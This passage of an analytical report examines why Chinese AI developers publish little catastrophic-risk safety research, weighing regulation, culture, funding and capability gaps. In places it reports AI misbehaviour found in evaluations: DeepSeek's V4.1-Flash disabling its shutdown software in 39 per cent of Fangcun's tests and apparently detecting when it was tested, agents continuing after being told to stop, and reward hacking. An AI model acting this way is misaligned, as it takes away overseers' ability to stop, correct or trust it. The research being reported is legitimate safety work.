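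The documents show the influence of these laws. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has headings on "systemic risk", a term from the EU's AI Act, and "critical safety incidents", a term from California's law. It sets risk tiers for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced a third version of Google DeepMind's policy, which covers more kinds of risk, and the company updated the policy again in April 2026.

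Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks before most of these laws existed, so the laws can explain why they revised their frameworks but not why they first wrote them. The same is largely true of xAI, which released a draft framework in February 2025, the deadline set by the Seoul commitments it had signed. By the end of May 2026, neither those commitments nor the later laws had led xAI to publish any of the papers the Institute counts.

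The leaders' research doesn't clearly follow the timing of regulation either. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI together published 38 safety papers in 2025 and 20 in the first five months of 2026. That is a somewhat faster rate, but five months is a short period, and Anthropic's rate hardly changed.

Laws produce frameworks more readily than research, partly because an official can easily check whether a company has published a policy, named the person responsible and reported its test results. The official would find it much harder to make a company discover how to tell whether a model is deceiving its overseers. A law that requires companies to publish dangerous-capability tests does produce some catastrophic-risk research, as defined here, but most of it applies known methods to a new model. Even the frameworks can be weak. The Institute complained that some lacked numerical thresholds,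 independent audits or a clear statement of who could stop a release.

Passing a law is not enough even to ensure that a developer has a framework. Mistral, which is based in the EU, still had none by June 2026.

### Is enforcement the real cause?

One objection to the regulatory explanation is that Chinese companies follow the content rules because the state enforces them, not because Chinese regulation is special.

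Regulation explains much of the pattern. The Standard reports that in 2023, Chinese companies delayed their chatbots for months while the Cyberspace Administration finished its rules on generative AI, then launched several major products soon after the rules took effect. The same companies did little in public about Frameworks 1.0 and 2.0, which carried no penalties. The timing of the American companies' framework updates suggests that they also respond to approaching legal deadlines.

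But enforcement can't be the whole cause, because it determines only whether a company obeys a rule, not what the rule requires. If the Cyberspace Administration used its filing system to require tests of whether models help with biological weapons, and enforced this as strictly as its rules on subversion, we would expect DeepSeek to run the tests. The relevant feature of Chinese regulation is therefore that it enforces its rules on content but not its advice on catastrophic risks, a combination any country could adopt.

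This version of the explanation is closer to the commercial one. The Chinese state enforces its content rules largely by controlling access to the market, and a company interested only in sales would respond to that pressure. Regulation then explains why these companies do so much content compliance, while the lack of demand can still explain why they do so little beyond what customers or regulators require.

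The agent-safety standard now being drafted could help distinguish between the two explanations. Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, told Reuters that it would be the first mandatory standard of its kind in the world. If it includes tests for loss of control, both explanations predict that Chinese companies will pass them, since they can't sell agents otherwise. The waiting explanation also predicts that companies will start publishing research on loss of control that the standard doesn't require, because the state will have told them that the risk matters. Companies that care only about sales would do only what the standard requires.

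## Whether culture and the spread of ideas explain the pattern

A law can make a company run a test, but what its staff choose to study depends partly on what they believe. People who explain the Chinese pattern by "culture" could mean that Chinese people are more relaxed about new technology, or that the Chinese word for safety makes people think of other problems. They could also mean that engineers at these companies think preventing catastrophe is not their job, or that the companies lacked the donors, meetings and founders that brought worries about AI into American and British laboratories.

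Chinese research institutes help distinguish between these possibilities. Their staff work in the same country, speak the same language and come from the same universities as the companies' staff, but the institutes don't depend on selling chatbots.

### Is China less worried about AI?

The Chinese public is more optimistic about AI than the American public. In a 2024 survey by the polling company Ipsos, 83 per cent of Chinese respondents thought products using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 per cent of Americans. Ipsos polls online, so its Chinese respondents are richer, more urban and better educated than the country as a whole, though AI companies recruit from much the same group.

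Public opinion, however, is a weak explanation for what companies research. Americans' doubts about AI did not lead xAI to publish safety papers, and people asked about AI in surveys are probably thinking about jobs, fraud or convenience rather than loss of control.

A stronger claim is that Chinese experts don't discuss catastrophe at all. The defence analyst Thomas Mahnken told a congressional hearing in June 2025 that he suspected there was "no parallel conversation" in China about the risks. A contributor to DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments on a 2026 speech by Xi Jinping, was more cautious and described existential risk from superintelligence as a mainly Western emphasis.

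Mahnken's suspicion was wrong. Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, told a Shanghai conference in 2024 that AI could become a new species far more powerful than people. "Certainly, if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated," he said (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*). Yao teaches at Tsinghua University, where Zhipu began, and many Chinese AI start-ups have hired people from his undergraduate programme.

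### Huang Tiejun, Zhou Bowen and Zhang Bo

Logogram's newsletter article *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* follows three other senior scientists over several years, mostly through speeches and articles in Chinese.

Huang Tiejun chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a state-backed laboratory. He wrote about a machine "superbrain" in 2015, and in 2021 he and six colleagues published one of the first substantial Chinese papers on the dangers of AGI. They drew on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and on Western technical work, and attributed the risk to models that nobody can interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and "uncontrollability of consciousness". Logogram found much of the paper confused. Huang and his colleagues used "consciousness" both for a useful ability to learn quickly and for a dangerous tendency to escape control. They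 also proposed evolving human values in software, and in the next paragraph called this extremely difficult.

In 2023 Huang signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4. He has since said that defences should speed up while capabilities continue to advance.

Zhou Bowen, who directs Shanghai AI Laboratory, argues that safety and capability should improve at the same rate. He calls this the AI-45° Law, after the line it would make on a graph. He introduced it soon after METR, an American group that tests AI models, published a similar graph, and Logogram suspects that he borrowed the idea. Zhou also wants researchers to "make safe AI" instead of making AI safe afterwards. His laboratory trained its main example, a model called SafeWork-R1, on worked examples of reasoning and then by reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. This is close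 to the standard training method, so it is unclear how much safety the laboratory built in from the start.

Zhang Bo, a founder of AI research at Tsinghua, worries more about present systems. He has called their unreliability "an immediate worry rather than a long-term concern". In 2022 he said that people had expected to lose control of machines only when they became as intelligent as humans, yet had already lost control of rather stupid ones. That year he took deepfake fraud seriously but dismissed the danger of people using AI to create weapons. He has also warned that people would lose control of machines more intelligent than themselves. Zhang is chief scientist at RealAI, which sells AI security products, so he has a commercial interest in the subject.

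Logogram chose these three because they are unusually vocal, so they don't represent Chinese researchers in general. They also have to stay within the limits set by the Communist Party. Some experts may talk about catastrophe to join a global elite of far-sighted scientists. But since most of their remarks were in Chinese and for Chinese audiences, their main purpose was probably not to reassure foreigners.

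Their views suggest that ideas can spread without the critics who would improve them. Logogram complains that these arguments were never tested in the kind of debate found on LessWrong, an online forum where much of the Western discussion of AI risk developed. Chinese scientists had read the Western literature by 2021, but a large community of people who debated it full time was harder to establish there.

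### What *anquan* means

The word *anquan*, which made the Chinese pledge harder to interpret, can mean protection against accidents and misuse (safety) or protection of the system itself against attack or theft (security). Concordia AI's report *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) translates it as "safety/security" where the context doesn't settle which is meant. The word also has a political sense. Chinese leaders have said for years that AI must be "safe/secure, reliable and controllable", and the Carnegie Endowment judged from the context that they mainly meant national security and China's control over its own technology. "Controllable" in such a sentence may mean that no foreign government can cut off the supply, rather than that people can stop a powerful system.

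Huawei and Zhejiang University used the word "safe" broadly when they released DeepSeek-R1-Safe, a retrained version of R1, in September 2025. According to *Huawei Unveils ‘Safe’ DeepSeek Model to Meet China’s AI Content Rules* (Jackson, 2025), "safe" meant that the model avoided toxic speech, politically sensitive content and incitement to crime. Its developers claimed that it blocked nearly all of 14 common kinds of malicious request, but its success rate against jailbreaks was a little above 40 per cent.

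The word *anquan* evidently doesn't keep people from thinking about catastrophe, since people at institutes use it and still do so. Zhang Bo, for example, distinguishes misuse (*lanyong*), which he would deter with laws and public pressure, from accidents (*wuyong*), which he would prevent with rigorous tests. The breadth of *anquan* can even help. A scholar at Tongji University in Shanghai has argued that existential risk from AI belongs under national security, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20*. That would give the risk higher priority, because national security outranks most other goals in China.

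The word *anquan* more plausibly matters inside companies. Lianhe Zaobao's *字节跳动设立AI安全与对齐部门 防范AI代理风险* reports that Chinese model developers have mostly put safety and alignment work under company-wide compliance. A manager who already has an *anquan* department, with staff and a budget, may feel that the company has dealt with safety. An American company can make the same mistake with a "trust and safety" team, so the Chinese word probably makes the confusion easier but isn't its main cause.

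### What people at the companies have said

Engineers at the four companies could know these arguments and still not see them as part of their job. Little first-hand evidence exists on this, and it comes mostly from leaders.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese business outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that the embargo on advanced chips was the company's problem and that money never had been. Visitors who wrote about their trip for Lawfare heard nearly every AI researcher they met in China complain about scarce computing power. A team that is short of chips may well leave the study of deception to laboratories with more of them, although much of this research needs far less computing power than training a new model.

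Liang also told 36Kr that nobody on the team behind DeepSeek's V2 model had returned from overseas. This fits the idea that DeepSeek had little personal contact with the circles where concern about AI catastrophe grew. Moonshot fits the idea less well, because its founder, Yang Zhilin, took his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and worked at Google's and Facebook's AI laboratories. If contact matters, contact with American machine-learning researchers was apparently not enough, and most of them weren't studying existential risk in that period either.

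Some people at the companies do express worry. Chen Deli, a senior DeepSeek researcher, told the World Internet Conference in November 2025 that he was optimistic about the technology but pessimistic about its effect on society. He worried mainly that AI could take over most human work within 10 to 20 years, a large-scale harm but a different one from misuse or loss of control. More recently, Tsinghua University's centre for international security, CISS, reported that Liang and the Z.ai co-founder Tang Jie had both discussed AGI in public and stressed safety evaluation and responsible deployment.

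A few public remarks can't show what thousands of engineers think, but they make it hard to argue that the leaders of DeepSeek and Z.ai have never encountered the subject. A company's leaders can accept that AGI is coming and needs testing, and still use any additional computing power to build a better coding agent.

### Catastrophic-risk research at Chinese institutes

If Chinese culture in general discouraged research on catastrophe, there should be little of it anywhere in China. But Concordia's 2024 report counted about 130 Chinese papers on the safety of frontier models in 13 months, with an average of six a month in seven months of 2023 and nearly 15 a month in the following six. It also identified 11 groups that did much of the work, most of them in universities.

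A group at Tianjin University tested language models for power-seeking and for willingness to cooperate with other AI systems. Researchers at Peking University studied how a weaker model might correct a stronger one, which is relevant to how people could supervise systems more capable than themselves. Concordia found much less work on interpreting the largest models.

The total is about the same as the 127 publications that the Future of Life Institute found at nine companies over more than three years, but the counts aren't comparable. Concordia included research on jailbreaks, watermarks and deepfake detection, much of which the Institute would probably have left out.

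*ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) comes from the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, whose director, Zeng Yi, also graded companies for the AI Safety Index. It divides AI risk into 94 categories under 20 headings. Seven headings cover basic matters such as privacy, illegal use and the behaviour of agents. Five cover newer dangers, including robots, scientific research and catastrophic risk, and eight cover particular industries. The researchers tested 22 models from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, first with ordinary prompts and then with five kinds of jailbreak.

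Nearly all the models did well on ordinary harmful content but much worse on risky agent behaviour, scientific knowledge with dangerous uses and existential risk. Some agents kept pursuing a goal after a person had told them to stop. Anthropic's Claude models were the safest overall, with DeepSeek's and OpenAI's close behind. Meta's Llama models looked safe until the researchers used jailbreaks, which raised their rate of harmful answers at least severalfold.

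Tong and colleagues suggest that developers have trained their models on familiar risks and neglected new ones. This fits the incentives created by Chinese rules and customers, but the American models showed the same weakness. The researchers also found that DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, a version tuned for long reasoning, was less safe on many measures than the ordinary V3.2, and they took this as support for a trade-off between reasoning and safety. One pair of models is weak evidence, since DeepSeek may have given the specialized version less safety training.

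Shanghai AI Laboratory's evaluations concentrate more on severe dangers. According to Tong and colleagues, the laboratory's main risk report covers tests of models in seven areas: cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, manipulation, deception and scheming, uncontrolled AI research, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems. The Future of Life Institute looked for tests by DeepSeek and Alibaba in five areas, all among these seven, and found none.

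The laboratory has since turned such testing into free software. *DeepSight* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes two tools. The first runs a model through more than 20 sets of safety tests, some of them on severe risks. Fixed rules or another model then judge the answers. The researchers trained one of these judge models on 87,000 examples.

The second tool records the internal activity of an open-weight model as it handles safe, harmful and borderline requests, and measures how far apart the three kinds are in that activity. Zhang and colleagues found that both too much and too little separation made a model less robust. A model that separates requests too crudely may treat harmless borderline ones as harmful and refuse them.

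No model ranked best on every severe risk. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking ranked last on manipulation, while some weaker models led in other areas. This ranking doesn't measure how much harm any of the models could do, but it shows that a model's good result on one risk is weak evidence of how it will do on another.

These projects rule out the broad version of the cultural explanation, because their researchers work in the same cities as the product companies and often trained at the same universities. But the commercial and regulatory explanations also predict such research at institutes, so the useful evidence is where the researchers' interest came from. Much of it evidently came from abroad. Huang's 2021 paper drew on Bostrom, and Zhou's law followed METR's graph. Zeng signed a 2023 statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, that compared the risk of extinction from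 AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Having no customers to serve may have allowed this research without prompting it.

BAAI and Shanghai AI Laboratory are an even closer comparison. The state backs both, neither depends on selling a chatbot, and the heads of both have warned about advanced AI. Yet according to Logogram, Shanghai AI Laboratory is one of China's most active centres of safety research and BAAI has produced little, even though BAAI's Huang was writing about the subject years before Shanghai's Zhou spoke about it in public. BAAI has done some safety testing, including joint work with Singapore, but Huang's concern was not enough to produce a research programme without someone assigning people and money to it.

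### How the China AI Safety and Development Association arose

The best-documented case of these ideas spreading in China is the founding of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which its backers present as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. Singer and colleagues reconstructed its history from dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents.

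They trace it to a few Chinese scientists who were concerned about catastrophic risk by the late 2010s. In November 2023, Britain invited China to a summit at Bletchley Park on the dangers of the most advanced models, where Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes. Several Chinese experts then wanted China to have one. At a BAAI conference in June 2024, Chinese panellists responded warmly when Max Tegmark raised the idea. A month later, the Communist Party's leaders called for a system to supervise AI safety, without defining which risks they had in mind.

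Rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai then tried to become the official institute, and some put up websites. The solution was CnAISDA, a network that did not make any one group the official institute. Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs, announced it in February 2025 at an event beside the Paris AI summit. Its members included Tsinghua, BAAI, Shanghai AI Laboratory and research bodies under the industry ministry. Its Chinese name puts development before safety, the reverse of the order in its English name.

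CnAISDA mainly represents China abroad. When Singer and colleagues wrote, it seemed to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own, while the British institute had more than 100 staff and £50 million a year. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* reports that CnAISDA hosted the first plenary session on AI safety at Shanghai's World AI Conference in July 2025.

Singer and colleagues see CnAISDA as evidence that ideas about AI safety can become established in a different political system when they fit national interests. They also suspect that the government supports it largely to gain a place in international discussions. They think its members may be influencing the leadership, and cite an April 2025 Politburo meeting that warned of "unprecedented risks". Geopolitechs is more sceptical, observing that much of the academic debate on AI governance seems to have little effect on policy. Both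 views can be right if experts can influence what leaders say about AI more easily than what officials require of companies, which matters more to the product companies.

### Who pays for safety research

In the West, people who feared advanced AI funded companies and research as well as arguing their case. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, invested early in DeepMind and later led Anthropic's first large funding round. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that treats AI catastrophe as one of its main causes, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute brought AI researchers together in Puerto Rico with people worried about superintelligence, and Elon Musk then funded $10 million in research grants. Such donors also supported students and small nonprofits, whose people the companies could later hire. Governments now contribute too. Amii (2026), a Canadian AI institute,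 describes an international fund for alignment research, led by Britain's AI Security Institute, that combines government and philanthropic money.

None of the four Chinese companies had an early backer of this kind. A Chinese backer like Tallinn might have changed DeepSeek, but Liang controlled the company and funded it himself, so an outside investor might not have had much influence.

Chinese safety research outside the companies depends heavily on the state, through BAAI, Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and public universities. The state mostly has other priorities. University of Marburg's *China’s AI Priorities Reflected in Latest Science Funding Call* (2026) describes a call for proposals from the National Natural Science Foundation of China that stressed AI for scientific discovery, in fields such as fusion energy and biomanufacturing, and offered fairly modest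 grants. A single call can't show how much the foundation spends on safety. Total Chinese spending on catastrophic-risk research is also hard to estimate, because these institutions do much other work. Huang has asked for investing as much in dealing with AI's risks as in developing it, but doubted that this was realistic.

Western philanthropists have shown some interest in filling the gap. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, was recruiting grantmakers with a background in China, according to a notice in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*. They may struggle to support the leading institutes directly. The US government has put BAAI on its Entity List, which restricts exports of American technology to it, and American politicians have proposed limits on joint AI research with China.

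### Do the ideas reach the product companies?

Some of this work comes from outside the companies. Fangcun AI, a safety group in Beijing whose core members come from Tsinghua, ran 34 tests on DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash in October 2026. Geo News' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that when the model detected that it was about to be shut down, it disabled the shutdown software in 39 per cent of tests. An explicit instruction to allow the shutdown cut this to 2 per cent. Fangcun warned that the model often seemed to detect that it was being tested, so it may act differently in ordinary use.

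Chinese researchers at Fangcun studied loss of control in a DeepSeek model, but DeepSeek had no part in the research. According to Geo News, Fangcun received no money, free computing or special access from the company, and DeepSeek did not immediately respond to a request for comment. This independence makes Fangcun more credible as a tester, but its findings are not evidence that DeepSeek's own engineers have worked on loss of control.

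Z.ai has closer links to the safety groups, and worked with Concordia AI on the framework it published in November 2026. Two other Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.AI, signed the Seoul commitments in Paris in 2025, after Z.ai had signed them. Alibaba has published a report on its alignment measures, its attempts to attack its own models and its tools for screening content. These subjects are closer to product alignment and content compliance.

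The clearest case of ideas and people reaching a Chinese product company is ByteDance, which is not one of the four. In October 2026 its AI research team, Seed, created a department called Model-Alignment & Preparedness. According to Lianhe Zaobao, the department will work on the safety of agents and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The department reports directly to Seed's head, Wu Yonghui, a former Google researcher. The News International's *China’s ByteDance makes major AI safety push with global hiring drive* adds that Seed planned to hire ten researchers in Beijing, Shanghai and San Jose, California, and promised them computing resources comparable to its frontier-model teams'.

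ByteDance's existing Responsible AI team moved into the new department. Concordia had listed that team among China's main safety groups in 2024, but left it off a map of Chinese cities because researchers in the United States had done the relevant work. The Center for AI Safety named one of the team's papers, on making models forget unwanted knowledge, among the best safety papers of 2023. The idea's traceable path from an American research community, through ByteDance staff in the United States, to a department with posts in Beijing is better evidence for the spread of ideas than any survey of national attitudes.

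But Seed's reason for the change was partly commercial. Its members reportedly concluded that whether a company can use its models on a large scale now depends on safety and alignment. The subject and some of the people came from Western research, but ByteDance set up the department only once its agents were so capable that it could not use them widely unless they were safe.

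## Whether distance from the frontier explains the pattern

ByteDance set up its new department only when its agents had become capable enough to warrant one. The frontier explanation generalizes from cases like this. It holds that developers behind the frontier can treat catastrophe as a remote risk, and will begin to study it when their own models become dangerous.

The explanation rests on three claims. A developer has little to test if its model can't write a working cyberattack. Anthropic and OpenAI usually meet new dangers first and publish much of what they learn, so a follower can wait and copy them. And a company short of chips and researchers will devote them to catching up rather than to safety. If these claims are right, a company's safety work should grow as its models improve, even if its customers, staff and legal duties stay the same.

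### How far behind are the Chinese models?

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on which GPT-5 scores 150. By this measure, American companies have built every frontier model since 2023, and Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. In a separate comparison of open-weight and closed models, Epoch AI found an average gap of four months, or 8 points, since January 2026. Chinese companies built most of the leading open models in that period, so the distance has probably shrunk, though the two comparisons don't cover quite the same models.

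A model's general ability is only a rough guide to how dangerous it is. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, compared the hacking skills of open and closed models. On 70 short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched one released five months before it. A longer test simulated an attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far in this test as a model almost seven months older. AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

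AISI warned that these results don't predict whether open models will match the jump in hacking ability that two American models made in April 2026. Moonshot's Kimi K3 had not matched it by the summer. In a joint evaluation by AISI and its American counterpart CAISI, published by NIST, K3 reached step 17 of the same simulated attack on average, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5. Yet Moonshot had said that K3's overall performance was close to that of Anthropic's Fable. Apparently, a company can come close to the frontier in the skills it sells and still be well behind in a dangerous one.

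The Decoder suggests that distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's answers, could explain the difference. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so training data taken from Claude's answers would contain few examples of advanced hacking. This explanation depends on the US government's unproven allegation that Moonshot copied Claude. If the allegation is true, Chinese companies may be able to sell competitive products for some time before they must deal with the dangers that Anthropic found in its own models.

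### Chips and money

Epoch AI also estimates how much computation went into training each model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Its figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 are speculative.

| Model | Developer | Release | ECI | Training computation (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 126.0 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 147.4 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ |
| gpt-oss-120b (open) | OpenAI | August 2025 | 140.8 | 4.9 × 10²⁴ |
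| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 150.0 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | December 2025 | 146.5 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ |
| GLM-4.7 | Z.ai | December 2025 | 144.6 | 4.4 × 10²⁴ |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | January 2026 | 148.2 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ |

On these estimates, Moonshot trained K2.5 with about an eleventh of the computation that OpenAI used for GPT-5, and K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 almost six months later.

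Chinese developers are short of chips but have learned to work around the shortage. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), an account of a Shanghai AI conference, calls it a "managed condition rather than a crisis". Engineers at the conference described Huawei's chips as roughly two generations behind the best international ones. Chinese companies still train their frontier models largely on foreign hardware, which they access through partners outside China.

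Several people at the conference argued that American export controls harm safety, because a laboratory short of chips will cut back on testing. They have an obvious interest in saying so, and testing costs too little to support their argument well. AISI ran its simulated network attack ten times per model. At the developers' advertised prices, ten runs would cost about $460 with GLM-5.2 and $12 with V4-Pro. Hiring specialists to design such a test costs far more, but several hacking benchmarks are public. A shortage of computing power better explains why a laboratory wouldn't do research that involves retraining a very large model.

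Lack of money was once a plausible explanation too. Z.ai's 2025 revenue was only $105 million, according to CAISI. But its market value rose from $7 billion at its listing in January 2026 to about $65 billion in July, when it also sold new shares.

### The record before the summer of 2026

Through the end of May 2026, Z.ai's and DeepSeek's models improved a great deal, but the companies' published safety work hardly changed. Z.ai's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose from 141.4 for GLM-4.6 in September 2025 to 149.9 for GLM-5.1 in April 2026. DeepSeek's rose by four points between May and December 2025. Neither company had a paper in the Future of Life Institute's count of safety research by the end of May 2026.

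The history of the American laboratories makes the pattern harder to explain by capability alone. Anthropic published seven safety papers in 2023, when GPT-4, with a score of about 126, was among the best models in the world. Z.ai's GLM-4.6 scored 15 points higher. If companies began safety research once their models reached some level of ability, Z.ai should have begun well before GLM-4.6.

Distance from the frontier, measured relative to a company's rivals, could reasonably explain why a follower leaves basic research to the leaders. In 2023 Anthropic had few others to learn from, whereas Z.ai in 2025 could read Anthropic's papers. But this doesn't explain the absence of tests on the follower's own models. Z.ai can't learn from Anthropic's results for Claude how much help GLM would give an attacker. And a danger that a leading model already poses is not very remote for a follower four to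 seven months behind.

The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports an evaluation in which GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind the leading American models in capability but far behind them in safety.

### What the companies changed in 2026

The clearest new step came on 14 August, when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but held back the weights for two weeks of safety testing and gave selected security firms access in controlled settings. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai had deliberately trained the model in simulated environments to find software flaws.

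Z.ai reports in its model card, *GLM-5.3*, that the model's hacking ability "developed faster than we expected" as training continued. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent, up from GLM-5.2's 77.2 and just above Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It improved more at turning flaws into working attacks. Its ExploitBench score was 54.4 per cent, up from GLM-5.2's 24.4, though Fable 5 and Sol both scored above 75. On another test, ExploitGym, GLM-5.3 solved 130 of 869 tasks when given six hours for each, while GLM-5.2 solved 39.

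The staged release counts as catastrophic-risk work because Z.ai named a large-scale danger and changed its plans to reduce it. It contributes little as research, since the model card covers how well GLM-5.3 hacks but includes no findings from the two weeks of safety testing, which other developers could have learned from. Z.ai also had a commercial interest in announcing the delay, because telling the public that a model is too dangerous to release immediately advertises how capable it is. On the same day, Z.ai claimed that its models had found more than 2,400 software flaws and offered to scan open-source projects for bugs.

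In October, Moonshot removed hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, which is also catastrophic-risk work. As a baseline, NIST's account of the earlier K3 evaluation says that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. But Moonshot acted while the hacking skills of this line of models were still well below the frontier. If distance from the frontier explained the pattern, one would have expected Z.ai or DeepSeek to do this first.

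DeepSeek's change is closer to product alignment. In October, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported on how DeepSeek mitigates reward hacking by its agents. Customers pay for agents that do the job they were given, so this work has a commercial purpose. It would also be catastrophic-risk research if DeepSeek published tests of whether an agent that cheats in training later deceives people in other settings.

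Z.ai did similar work on GLM-5.3, using a method close to quality control. DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes how a separate AI agent checked that each training task was solvable and then graded the model's attempts. Z.ai built each grader without showing it the reference solution, and trusted a grader only if it accepted a correct solution and rejected an unfinished one. These checks make it harder for the model to earn a reward for work it has not done.

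ByteDance has created two departments that are easy to confuse. Its Seed research team set up the alignment department that plans to study biological and chemical risks, which would count as catastrophic-risk work once the department publishes. TechNode describes a separate AI data and safety department led by a former TikTok executive. It grew out of a data team formed in 2023, and its reported tasks are finding, generating, cleaning and checking training data. Despite the department's name, most of these tasks are product work, with perhaps some content compliance.

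The best evidence for the frontier explanation comes from two Chinese developers, Z.ai and Moonshot. After years of publishing almost nothing on large-scale misuse, both took real steps against it within about ten weeks of each other. Both steps concerned hacking, the dangerous skill in which Chinese models had visibly improved.

DeepSeek's record is evidence against distance from the frontier as the explanation. In Z.ai's own comparison, an August version of DeepSeek's V4-Pro scored 83.3 per cent on CyberGym, barely below GLM-5.3. Yet DeepSeek does not appear to have delayed releasing the weights or limited the model's hacking ability. V4-Pro may be weaker at turning flaws into attacks. If it is not, two companies with similarly capable models, in the same country and under the same rules, responded differently.

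### The framework for open-weight models

In November, Z.ai and Concordia AI published *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a guide to managing the risks of powerful open models. It adapts an earlier framework by Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, which often assumes that a developer can watch its users, restrict access and withdraw a model. A developer can do none of these things with weights that people have downloaded.

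The process has six stages. A developer first identifies the risks, then sets thresholds for unacceptable risk. It analyses how the model compares with those thresholds, evaluates whether to release it, and takes measures to reduce the remaining risk. The last stage, governance, covers who is responsible for these steps, including companies that later host or modify the model.

The thresholds come from the earlier framework, which has "red lines" for unacceptable outcomes and "yellow lines" for early warnings. To apply them to open models, Tse and colleagues weigh four things:

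- the deployment environment, meaning where and under what controls people use the model
- the threat source, which includes attackers and faults in the model itself
- the enabling capability, or what a skilled person could get the model to do after retraining it
- societal resilience, such as how well defenders can repair software or detect an attack

A model crosses the threshold when the first three dimensions together exceed what the fourth can absorb. For example, a model that can break into hospital networks could be over the threshold this year and under it later, once hospitals have fixed the flaws it exploits. Tse and colleagues ask for a "holistic judgment" and give no numerical scores for the four dimensions, so two developers could reach opposite conclusions about the same model and both claim to have followed the framework.

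The result puts the model in one of three zones. In the green zone, the developer publishes the weights. In the yellow zone, it releases the model in stages or only to approved users. In the red zone, it suspends the release. Tse and colleagues cite GLM-5.3 as an example of a staged release.

They recommend retraining a model for dangerous tasks before release, as an attacker might, because ordinary tests only show how it behaves with its safeguards intact. They also rate filtering training data among the most durable defences, since someone who downloads the model cannot reactivate a skill it never learned. Moonshot's step in October was therefore more valuable than another round of refusal training would have been. Methods that try to remove knowledge after training are much weaker, and researchers have broken some of them by retraining the model on as few as ten unrelated examples.

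Tse and colleagues recommend the most intensive testing for open models that exceed the closed frontier, standard tests for those that match it, and "lighter-touch measures" for those well below it. They reason that a model adds little danger if attackers can already get the same help elsewhere. So Z.ai's staff have now endorsed, as good practice, the idea that safety work should depend on distance from the frontier. The reasoning is sound only if the comparison is with help that attackers can actually get. A weaker open model without safeguards may be more useful to them than a stronger closed one that refuses their requests and gets them reported.

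Tse and colleagues left loss of control out of their list of risks because they found no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. They promise to add it if such evidence appears. That is defensible in a document about open release, and the companion framework covers the subject. But the borrowed red lines also include loss of control, so the omission is only partial and somewhat confusing.

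The argument for the omission is also weaker than it looks, because open release makes a fault harder to repair even if it doesn't make a model more likely to resist control. When Fangcun AI found that DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash sometimes disabled software meant to shut it down, DeepSeek could correct its own service but not the copies that people had downloaded. Tse and colleagues themselves warn that a flaw in an open model, such as the ability to game monitoring, spreads to everything built on it.

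The framework does not bind Z.ai. Three of the eight named contributors are Z.ai staff, but the text consists of recommendations to developers in general and includes no commitment by Z.ai to follow them. Z.ai would still need to adopt the recommendations as company policy to keep its Seoul promise in full.

### Misuse and loss of control

Concordia AI also runs the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, on which it tests models independently of their developers. In its report on the first quarter of 2026, it found that safeguards against misuse had improved while safety against loss of control had stagnated. It launched a second version of the platform on 19 July, and by 12 August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. New tests can change an index even when the models stay the same, so the significance of the rise depends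 on whether Concordia AI also scored older models on the new version.

The split between misuse and loss of control in the first-quarter results fits poorly with the frontier explanation, which predicts more work on both as models improve. A supporter could argue that misuse is already happening and loss of control is not, which is how officials at CAICT ranked the two, but shutdown tests and escapes from test environments have already shown early forms of loss of control. Pressure from customers and regulators may explain the split instead, because a chatbot that helps a criminal can soon embarrass its developer. Graylin and colleagues likewise found that loss of control was largely absent from Chinese laboratories' priorities in July 2026, although some safety institutes were paying it more attention.

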